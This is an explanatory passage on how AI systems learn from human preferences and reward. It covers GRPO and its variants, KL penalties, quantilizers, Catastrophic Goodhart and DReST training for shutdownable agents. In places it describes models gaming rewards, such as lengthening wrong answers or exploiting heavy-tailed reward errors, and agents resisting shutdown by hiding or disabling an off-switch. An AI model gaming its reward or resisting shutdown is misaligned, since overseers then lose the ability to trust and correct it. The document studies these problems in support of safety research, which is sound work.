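A scale of labels ranks preferences by strength, but it doesn't establish that one strong preference is worth three weak ones. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If someone would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first should be worth five times as much as the second.

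Whitfill and Slocum were mainly concerned with trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one chatbot answers the first of two prompts better, and another chatbot answers the second better. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then make identical comparisons but want different chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always choose the right one.

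With prices, the reward model can use least squares to fit its score gaps to the amounts people state. If each unit is worth a dollar, the fitted gap for the ten people is 3.4 in favour of B, which is the true average difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that regression on people's utilities recovers the average even when the differences between them are hidden.

Whitfill and Slocum collected prices from five raters for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The raters said giving a price took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than making a choice. In one experiment, the researchers compared two candidate models that differed on three prompts, so that a rater could say which model they preferred overall. Training with prices selected the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training with choices alone.

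The benefits were smaller for a full chatbot. Both versions gave the preferred answer about 51 per cent of the time on held-out prompts. When prompts with higher prices counted for more, the version trained with prices scored 56.7 per cent and the other 52.8 per cent. The price-trained version did worse on questions of style, at 55.6 against 66.7 per cent, as would be expected if it had given up some style for substance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent, a large relative gain, though the model still lost most of its comparisons.

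The raters never paid, so they had little reason to be accurate. If people knew that their prices would shape a chatbot, those with strong opinions could exaggerate. Money is also a poor common scale when some people have far more than others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by their standard deviation so that someone who names high prices for everything doesn't dominate the result. But this also removes any real difference between people who care a lot about the answers and people who hardly care. That does little harm in their study, which aims to represent a single developer's preferences, but it would matter more for a chatbot meant to serve the public.

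### Careful people and careless people

An AI could learn what people value from their behaviour as well as from their comparisons. A standard assumption is that people, like the Boltzmann-rational robot, choose option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(a)}$, where $r(a)$ is how much they value the option and $\beta$ is again how consistently they act on their preferences. Only the product $\beta r$ appears in the formula, so the AI can infer only that product from their choices.

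Suppose Anna values tea 0.2 units more than coffee and has a $\beta$ of 10. Ben values it 2 units more and has a $\beta$ of 1. Multiplying the difference in value by $\beta$ gives 2 for both, so each chooses tea 88 per cent of the time. We can't learn that Ben cares more than Anna but chooses less carefully, however many more choices between drinks we observe.

Skalse and colleagues studied this kind of uncertainty for both demonstrations and comparisons, and asked when it would affect what someone does with the learned reward. For a robot that serves only Anna, confusing her with Ben is harmless, because only the scale of her rewards changes. But if the robot has to choose one drink for both Anna and a third person who prefers coffee by 1 unit, its choice depends on whether it has confused Anna with Ben. Adding different people's preferences together requires a common scale, which their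 choices don't provide.

The uncertainty can matter for one person too. Ben might be careful when he buys a car and careless when he orders lunch. If an AI assumes that his $\beta$ is always the same, it will underestimate how much he cares about lunch. Choices between gambles give better evidence because they show the ratio between the strengths of two of his preferences, as they did for the robot's letter and parcel, but they don't show whether he cares more about lunch than Anna does.

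A person's beliefs also affect how strong their preferences appear. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a chess player who cares only about winning often prefers clips in which the opponent loses their queen. The apparent strength of the player's desire to capture queens then depends on how much they think doing so helps them win.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann stated the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. When people may be irrational in unknown ways, many combinations of reward function and planner can explain the same behaviour. A chess player who loses badly might be trying to win and playing poorly, trying to lose and playing perfectly, or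 moving the pieces by habit and wanting nothing.

More observations do not show which explanation is right, because each one can predict every move. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either, since some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. For example, the explanation that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do needs no separate account of human error. To rule out such explanations, an AI needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot provide them. People make these assumptions about one another all the time, for instance when they take regret as a sign that someone acted against their own wishes.

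### Building a utility function from partial preferences

In a 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function, Armstrong proposed a way to supply some of the missing assumptions. He starts with what people think as well as what they do. When someone imagines getting soaked on the walk home and decides the bus would be better, they compare two situations that differ in a few respects and leave everything else in the background. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. It covers only the situations the person has in mind, so it does not rank the bus against walking on a sunny day or against a new job.

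A person has many of these preferences, and some conflict. Armstrong proposes to weight them, extend them to situations the person has not considered, and combine them into one utility function. He also includes preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be less lazy, which can change the weights of the others.

Suppose a commuter's dislike of getting wet has a weight of 3 and their wish for exercise has a weight of 1. On a rainy day the bus scores 2 higher than walking, and on a dry day walking scores 1 higher than the bus. If the commuter wishes they minded the rain less, that wish might reduce the weight on getting wet to 1.5. The bus would still score higher in the rain, but only by 0.5, so a second reason to walk could now change the decision.

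Armstrong's research agenda starts from the comparisons people make in their heads, which show which outcome a person regards as better even if they then act against it. This avoids having to infer everything from behaviour, but it doesn't settle how strong each preference is. Someone still has to decide how a vivid fear compares with a calm conviction, and how to put the two on one scale before adding them. Different reasonable choices would give different utility functions for the same person. Armstrong accepted this and aimed for an adequate result instead of a uniquely correct one. His agenda is not a working method, and its first step, identifying the mental comparisons, is an unsolved problem.

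## How hard fine-tuning pushes towards reward

Developers use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model. If this turned the language model into an exact maximiser, it would always give the highest-scoring answer, whatever the scale of the scores. The scale does matter when developers add a KL penalty, as they often do, but one of the most common training methods removes the scale from the scores.

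### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability after training. With the penalty, training aims for the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence. It is the logarithm of the factor by which each answer has become more likely, averaged over the trained model's answers. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty; in the discussion of reward models, it instead stood for the consistency of people's choices.

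To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. The expected reward changes in proportion to $r_A - r_B$, and the penalty changes in proportion to $\beta$ times the difference between the two logarithms. At the best policy these must be equal, since otherwise a further move would help. So $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has the same value for every answer, which gives

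$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 10 per cent of the time and answer B otherwise, and A's reward is higher by 1. The odds of A start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the best policy gives A when its reward is higher by 1 and when it is higher by 0.5.

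| $\beta$ | Advantage of 1 | Advantage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 94.3% |

In the formula, $r$ and $\beta$ appear only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the model gives A only 23 per cent of the time, because giving A every time would add 0.9 to the expected reward but 2.3 to the penalty. When $\beta = 0.1$, the same change adds only 0.23 to the penalty, and the model gives A almost every time.

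The less often the starting model gives an answer, the larger the advantage that answer needs. An answer that the starting model gives once in a billion times needs an advantage of about $21\beta$ to reach even odds, and an answer it never gives keeps a probability of zero.

### Weak desire, habit or noise

A model that gives A 23 per cent of the time could be an agent that cares mildly about reward and is mildly attached to its old answers. It could equally be an agent that cares ten times as much about reward and is ten times as attached to its old answers, since $r/\beta$ is the same. More observations of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

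Noise is easier to distinguish from habit. The Boltzmann-rational robot had no habits and made more mistakes when less was at stake. At a sensitivity of 1, it would choose A 73 per cent of the time, however familiar A was. The KL-penalised model also gives A 73 per cent of the time if A and B were equally likely before fine-tuning, but only 23 per cent of the time if A started at 10 per cent. One could therefore test for habit by keeping the reward gap fixed and varying how familiar the answers are.

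Another test is to reduce the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it departs from its most likely answer. If only noise kept an agent from maximising reward, reducing the noise would make it give answer A more often. In the KL-penalised model at $\beta = 1$, halving the temperature instead lowers A's share from 23 to 8 per cent, and at a temperature of zero the model always gives B.

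To tell a mild desire from a strong one held back by habit, we would need to look at behaviour that the formula does not describe. For example, we could let the agent revise its answer if it gives up something small in return. If it strongly wanted the better-scoring answer but kept slipping into the familiar one, we would expect it to accept this trade, just as people who want to break a habit pay for reminders. The result would be suggestive at best, because a model might also revise its answers out of habit. The penalty exists only during training. Afterwards the model has a set of probabilities, which it could have without ever having weighed reward against anything.

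### A method that ignores the size of rewards

The formula assumes that training responds to how large the rewards are. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does so only in part. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the method, and developers use it widely to train models that reason through problems step by step. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and training gives each answer an advantage

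$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two answers earn 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If they earn 0.50 and 0.51, the mean is 0.505, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are again −1 and 1, so a difference of 0.01 pushes the model as hard as a difference of 1. If both answers earn 0.50, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions "zero-variance prompts".

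So even if a reward model learned that correcting dangerous medical advice matters far more than correcting a spelling error, GRPO would push equally hard for both. Adding a KL penalty does not restore the scale of the rewards. When the penalty is a separate term in the objective, halving the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so it no longer has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient $\beta$.

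With a single question and no penalty, the division changes only how fast the model learns, because the best answer stays the same. The division matters more when the model cannot do well on every question at once, because improvements that the designers meant to be trivial then count as much as important ones.

It also matters whether the small differences in reward are mistakes by the scorer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible squared error in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth, this minimum rises a hundredfold.

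*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, so that training automatically takes larger steps on some questions than on others.

Critics also object that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions that are very easy or very hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that questions whose answers nearly all score the same get the strongest push, and evenly split ones very little. That is true of individual answers but not of whole questions. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one 0.38, compared with −1 and 1 in an even split. But according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the whole update for a question is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 0.33 for the lopsided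 group and 0.5 for the even one. Without the division, it would be proportional to the variance, which is 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore raises the lopsided question's weight from 44 to 66 per cent of the even one's.

### Putting some of the scale back

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 push a hundredth as hard as rewards of 0 and 1.

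Dr. GRPO also removes a second division. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 words is penalised a tenth as much per word as a wrong answer of 100 words. A model can therefore soften the penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO kept lengthening the answers even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without loss of accuracy. However, these results are weak evidence about the first division, because Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both at once and the second one's most direct effect is on length.

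Many developers reward several things at once, and adding the rewards before normalising them loses more information. Suppose each answer can earn one point for being correct and one for keeping to a required format. In a group of two where one answer scores zero, the other gets the same advantage whether it scores one point or two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives the two-point answer twice the advantage of the one-point answer. *Decomposer* (2026) also supports normalising separately, because the reward that varies most can dominate a plain sum, whatever weights the designers chose.

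NVIDIA researchers tested their method, GDPO, on tool calling, in which a model has to call outside programs in a fixed format. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When the researchers kept GRPO but dropped the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 per cent and the model never used the right format, down from 4.7 per cent of the time before training. They suggest that dropping the division made training unstable. Liu, Dong and colleagues note that DeepSeek nevertheless dropped it for its V3.2 model.

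GDPO did better than GRPO on most mathematics tests, where the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Trained with GDPO, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.1 per cent on AIME, a set of competition problems, and 93.9 per cent on the easier MATH set. With GRPO, it scored 50.2 per cent and 94.1 per cent. Both methods lowered its AIME score from 55.4 per cent, but before training it had exceeded the length limit on 86 per cent of its attempts.

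The same experiments show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect on behaviour. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The researchers attribute this to the length reward being easier to earn: a model can learn to write less within about a hundred training steps, so it earns that reward first, whatever its weight.

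Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent, and 12.3 per cent of answers were too long. With the length reward restricted in this way, lowering its weight did steadily loosen the limit. But GDPO divides each reward by its own spread, so the difference between format scores of 0.50 and 0.51 still counts as much as the difference between 0 and 1.

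### Whether reasoning models still train with the penalty

The KL penalty keeps a model close to the kind of answers on which its reward model is accurate. Much of the training of reasoning models has no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest type of post-training, a program checks whether an answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty is then largely unnecessary. They remove it by setting $\beta$ to zero, which also saves the memory needed for a copy of the starting model.

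Recent papers differ on whether to use the penalty. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* trains without it, while *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model to search for documents and keeps the penalty. Neither shows whether the largest AI companies use it.

Training without the penalty usually still includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction in one update. But small changes accumulate, so twenty updates that each raise a probability by 20 per cent raise it 38-fold in total. With $\beta$ at zero, the best policy is the one that maximises reward, and a model falls short of it because training ended or failed to find anything better. Such a model may behave just like one that has settled on a compromise between reward and the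 penalty, but further training would change only the model trained without the penalty.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit the push towards reward. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people would take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. With $q = 1$, it imitates people. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches an agent that always takes the best action people would ever take.

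The method limits how much harm the agent can do even when nobody has said what counts as harm. Let $D(a)$ be the ordinary probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Every action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times likelier and every action below it drops to zero, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. (An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between.) If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that an action does, then

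$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the ordinary level.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a hospital porter's trips blocks an emergency exit, and that these are the fastest trips. A robot that maximises speed blocks the exit every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 1,000 trips, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most once in 100. These limits describe the worst case, in which all the harmful actions score well. If the designers don't know which actions are harmful, no other method gives a better guarantee for the same performance.

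A quantilizer does less well at its task than a maximiser. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve, a random choice from the top 10 per cent averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and one from the top 1 per cent averages 2.67. The best of a million ordinary actions would average about 4.9. A quantilizer also never takes an action that the ordinary distribution excludes, however useful.

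The guarantee weakens over many decisions. If a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and the agent quantilizes each one with $q = 0.1$, the disaster could become $10^{10}$ times more likely. Designers could instead have the agent choose among whole plans, which limits the increase to a factor of 10 again, but the agent then gets only one round of selection for all ten choices. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that everything depends on the choice of the ordinary distribution.

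Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds when the stated reward leaves out harms, but not when it also leaves out benefits of unlimited size. Ordinary behaviour may be acceptable on average only because large benefits offset large harms, and an agent that selects by the stated reward might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

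Carey tested the idea in three simple games, giving each agent a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. Agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

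Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best of a few hundred or a few thousand human demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal. The difficulty of getting beyond an approximation is a large part of why training a true quantilizer remains an unsolved problem. If people take some dangerous action once in a billion times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ must take it at most once in 100 million, and a few thousand demonstrations are too few to check whether a network stays within that limit. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of another approach to cautious AI also called training a quantilizer an open problem.

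A developer can get a similar guarantee without training by sampling $N$ answers from an ordinary model and using the one that scores highest. No answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely, because an answer has to be among the samples to be chosen. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten samples averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the quantilizer with the same limit. But each answer then takes ten times as much computation to produce, and training a network to imitate the chosen answers removes the guarantee.

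### Staying close and gaining nothing

A quantilizer limits the factor by which any single action can become more likely, whereas the KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that factor. A few rare answers can therefore become enormously more likely while barely increasing the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this defeats the purpose of the penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

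The paper treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The important property of the error is how quickly large values become rare. An error has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Incomes and stock-market returns, which sometimes take extreme values, are familiar examples.

One possible policy behaves like the starting model except that it raises the total probability of answers with errors above $t$ to $10/t$. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, with a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$. In every row, the policy adds at least about 10 to the average reward.

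| Errors above | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, more extreme answers are so rare to begin with that using them doesn't reduce the divergence. With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the answers get more extreme, while the gain in reward stays the same. Since 10 can be replaced with any larger number, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence below any given level. The formula for the KL-penalised policy doesn't apply here, since $Z$ is infinite and no policy is best.

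A fine-tuned model can give its usual answers 99,999 times in 100,000 and, the remaining time, an answer with a huge score for reasons unrelated to quality. Its true utility is no better than the starting model's. If true utility has a light tail, a policy that differs so little from the starting model cannot have improved it much. Quantilizers don't escape the problem entirely. Their bound on harm still holds, but Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting only answers above a very high score also leaves true utility at its ordinary average when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true utility.

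These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that if the penalty has a fixed weight, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, perhaps with some real improvement. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. The model can then raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the target by giving up some of the quality of its other answers.

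The researchers tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail, although the larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score highly, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing that text 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so it was a very poor exploit. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, and newer reward models could differ.

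Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if utility and error are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. If the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for mediocre ones, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, and selecting them gains nothing. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

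A reward with an upper limit, such as one from a program that marks answers right or wrong, rules out the heavy-tailed case. GRPO has a similar effect, because dividing by the standard deviation limits how large an advantage one answer can get. In a group of eight, an exploit that scores a million when the other answers score 0 gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. Training would still reinforce the exploit whenever it appeared, but making it more extreme would not increase its advantage.

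Capping the reward has a drawback when extreme values reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits have a heavy tail. If its designers cap the reward for gains and losses, the agent has no reason to care whether a bad trade loses slightly more than the cap or bankrupts the firm.

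## Agents trained to have no preference between some outcomes

An agent with a large goal and a small one still has an exchange rate between them. Other agents might have no exchange rate between some outcomes, because they neither prefer one to the other nor count the two as equally good. Philosophers and economists call such preferences incomplete. Researchers have used reward to train agents that choose as if they had no preference about how long they keep running, although a reward maximiser seems unable to have incomplete preferences. It scores every outcome with a number, and for any two outcomes, either one number is higher or the two are equal.

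### A missing preference is not a tie

Suppose the delivery robot can work a short shift with 4 deliveries or a long shift with 9, and it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. It may be indifferent, ranking the two as exactly equal, or it may have no ranking of them at all. We can tell which by making one option slightly better. If the short shift now has 5 deliveries, an indifferent robot will choose it every time, because any improvement breaks a tie. A robot with no ranking will still sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. People are often like this too. Someone torn between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer will probably still be torn if the law firm offers another $100 a year.

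No single utility function can represent the second robot's preferences, because it would have to assign the long shift the same number as each short shift, even though the robot prefers one short shift to the other.

A set of utility functions can represent an agent that has no preference between some outcomes. For example, a robot that serves two wards might treat any weight on the first ward between 0.4 and 0.6 as reasonable, with the remaining weight on the second. It prefers one plan to another only if the plan scores higher at every weight in that range. Ten deliveries to the first ward score between 4 and 6, and so do ten to the second, but each plan scores higher at some weights, so the robot prefers neither. It still has no preference if the first ward gets an eleventh delivery, because at a weight of 0.4 that plan scores 4.4 against 6. The robot will reliably choose the first ward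 only if it can make more than 15 deliveries there instead of ten to the second.

### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what this assumes about goals. Besides independence and the condition about time, both described earlier, there are three requirements:

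- Completeness: given any two gambles over courses of events, the agent prefers one or ranks them equally.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet every requirement except the one about time, designers could still reward each step by the utility it adds, but that reward might depend on everything that has happened so far.

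Completeness also affects whether we can measure how strong a preference is. Bowling and colleagues show how to compare strengths using only choices between gambles. If an agent prefers A to B and C to D, the two preferences are equally strong when the agent is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. An agent with incomplete preferences may not rank the two coin tosses, in which case neither preference is stronger, but they are not equally strong either.

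Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a reward function cannot express goals that involve incomparable values. They give happiness and justice as possible examples, and ask what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. A designer who writes one reward for two such values has already decided that they can be traded off at some rate. The paper recommends that researchers learn what reward rules out and be open to other ways of describing goals, without abandoning reward.

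### A reward for choosing at random

One line of research seems to provide a counterexample. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to build agents that let people shut them down even if the agents' goals have turned out badly. An agent that prefers to run for longer has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that prefers to stop early has a reason to misbehave so that someone will switch it off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that have the same time until shutdown. A delivery robot trained this way would prefer 9 deliveries to 8 in a long shift and 5 to 4 in a short one, but it would have no preference between any long shift and any short one.

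Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to produce this pattern, which they call DReST. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same small world, collecting coins, and in each round it can choose how long to run. It cannot remember earlier rounds or tell one round from another. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

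where $N$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect at the length it chose. Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The more often the agent has already chosen a length, the less it earns by choosing that length again.

With two rounds, two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that always collects everything it can, so that $c/m$ adds up to 1, earns 1 in the first round, whatever length it picks. If it picks the same length again, the exponent is $1 - 1/2$, and it earns $0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.95$ in the second round. If it switches, the exponent is $-1/2$, and it earns about 1.05.

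| Choice of lengths | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same length twice | 1 | 0.949 | 1.95 |
| A fair coin in each round | 1 | 1.001 on average | 2.00 |
| A different length each time | 1 | 1.054 | 2.05 |

Switching lengths every round would be best, but the agent can't do this deliberately because it doesn't know which round it is in. The best policy it can follow is to choose each length with equal probability. A policy that chooses one length nine times in ten earns 1.97. The agent still has ordinary preferences within each length, since collecting only half the coins would halve its reward.

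Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy chooses all lengths equally often in any series of more than one round. Under the formula, this is true for two rounds but not for every series. Over 64 rounds, an agent that picks one length 70 per cent of the time earns an average of 67.6, while an agent that chooses by fair coin earns 66.9, because the reward for the neglected length keeps growing. The difference is only about 1 per cent, and an agent that always picked the same length would earn 18.8.

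This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues, because the DReST reward gives a complete ranking of whole series of rounds, with a mixed series above a uniform one. The agent lacks a preference only within a single round, where a policy that maximises reward over the series treats neither length as better. A designer can therefore reward an agent for behaving as if two outcomes were incomparable, although no reward makes them incomparable.

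The behaviour also passes the small-improvement test. If the best long run improves from 9 coins to 10, $m$ also rises from 9 to 10, so a perfect long run earns the same reward as before and the agent still picks the long run half the time.

### Results in a small grid

Thornley and colleagues tested the reward in a grid where an agent had four steps to collect coins. By stepping on a button it could extend the round to eight steps, enough to reach a coin worth 3 instead of one worth 2. They measured two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

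$$-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the probability of choosing length $l$. With two lengths, it is 1 for a fair coin, 0.47 for a coin that favours one side nine times in ten, and 0 for an agent that never varies.

After 131,072 rounds, ten agents trained with DReST had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. Ten agents rewarded simply with the value of each coin had a neutrality of 0.20 and a usefulness of 0.94. A neutrality of 0.20 corresponds to choosing one length about 97 per cent of the time. Both kinds of agent learned at about the same speed.

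In a real task, designers may not know $m$, the best possible result for each length. The researchers therefore tested the formula without it in another grid, where one coin was worth 1 and the other's value ranged from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At a neutrality of 0.5, an agent chooses its less common length about 11 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of $m$ may therefore be enough to keep an agent choosing at random, although not with equal odds.

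### A missing preference or a habit of randomising

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random. An agent that chooses at random might still have a preference in the ordinary sense of the word. It may want to keep running but have learned to randomise whenever it chooses how long to run, just as a guest who wants the last slice of cake may have learned to say that he doesn't mind.

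These explanations predict different behaviour when the agent can pay to change the odds. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that chooses its run length at random, then pays to make a longer run more likely, to a person who freely decides something by tossing a coin, then pays to bias the coin when they could have just picked the option they wanted. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove this waste from capable agents, so that an agent that chooses between lengths at random will also refuse to pay to make a particular length more likely.

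This refusal would stop an agent from resisting shutdown, but only under further assumptions. One is that resisting always has a drawback, meaning that whenever the agent could resist, it could also allow shutdown in a way that is better at some length and no worse at any other. For example, a delivery robot that hides from its operator loses time it could use for deliveries. But if disabling the off-switch also increased its speed, the robot would have a reason to disable the switch other than staying on.

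Thornley proves that with certain other conditions, preferences only between equal lengths lead to a rule he calls Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. When two gambles $X$ and $Y$ could both lead to the same lengths, the agent chooses $X$ if

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if shutdown comes at length $l$. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Leaving out the probabilities makes the agent act as if it could not affect when it will stop.

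For instance, an AI writing a legal summary might have a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, which would give the summary a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a later one, which would give it a score of 9. It could spend time on a script that lowers the chance of an early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores would drop to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score runs it. An agent that follows Neutrality+ adds the two scores without weighting them by probability. The total is 12 without the script and 8 with it, so this agent doesn't run it.

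### Tests on neural networks and language models

Cullen and colleagues first trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. On the new grids, the DReST agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. Ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

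They also fine-tuned language models. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, covers four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In training, each model read 2,048 task descriptions and chose when it would be shut down, and usually also whether to do better or worse work. The researchers compared DReST with fine-tuning that rewarded only the task score.

On 500 new questions about unfamiliar kinds of task, the DReST models had neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for the models trained on scores. A fair coin would have scored only about 0.90, because the estimate used eight answers per question. All the models had usefulness of at least 0.99, so they almost never chose the worse work.

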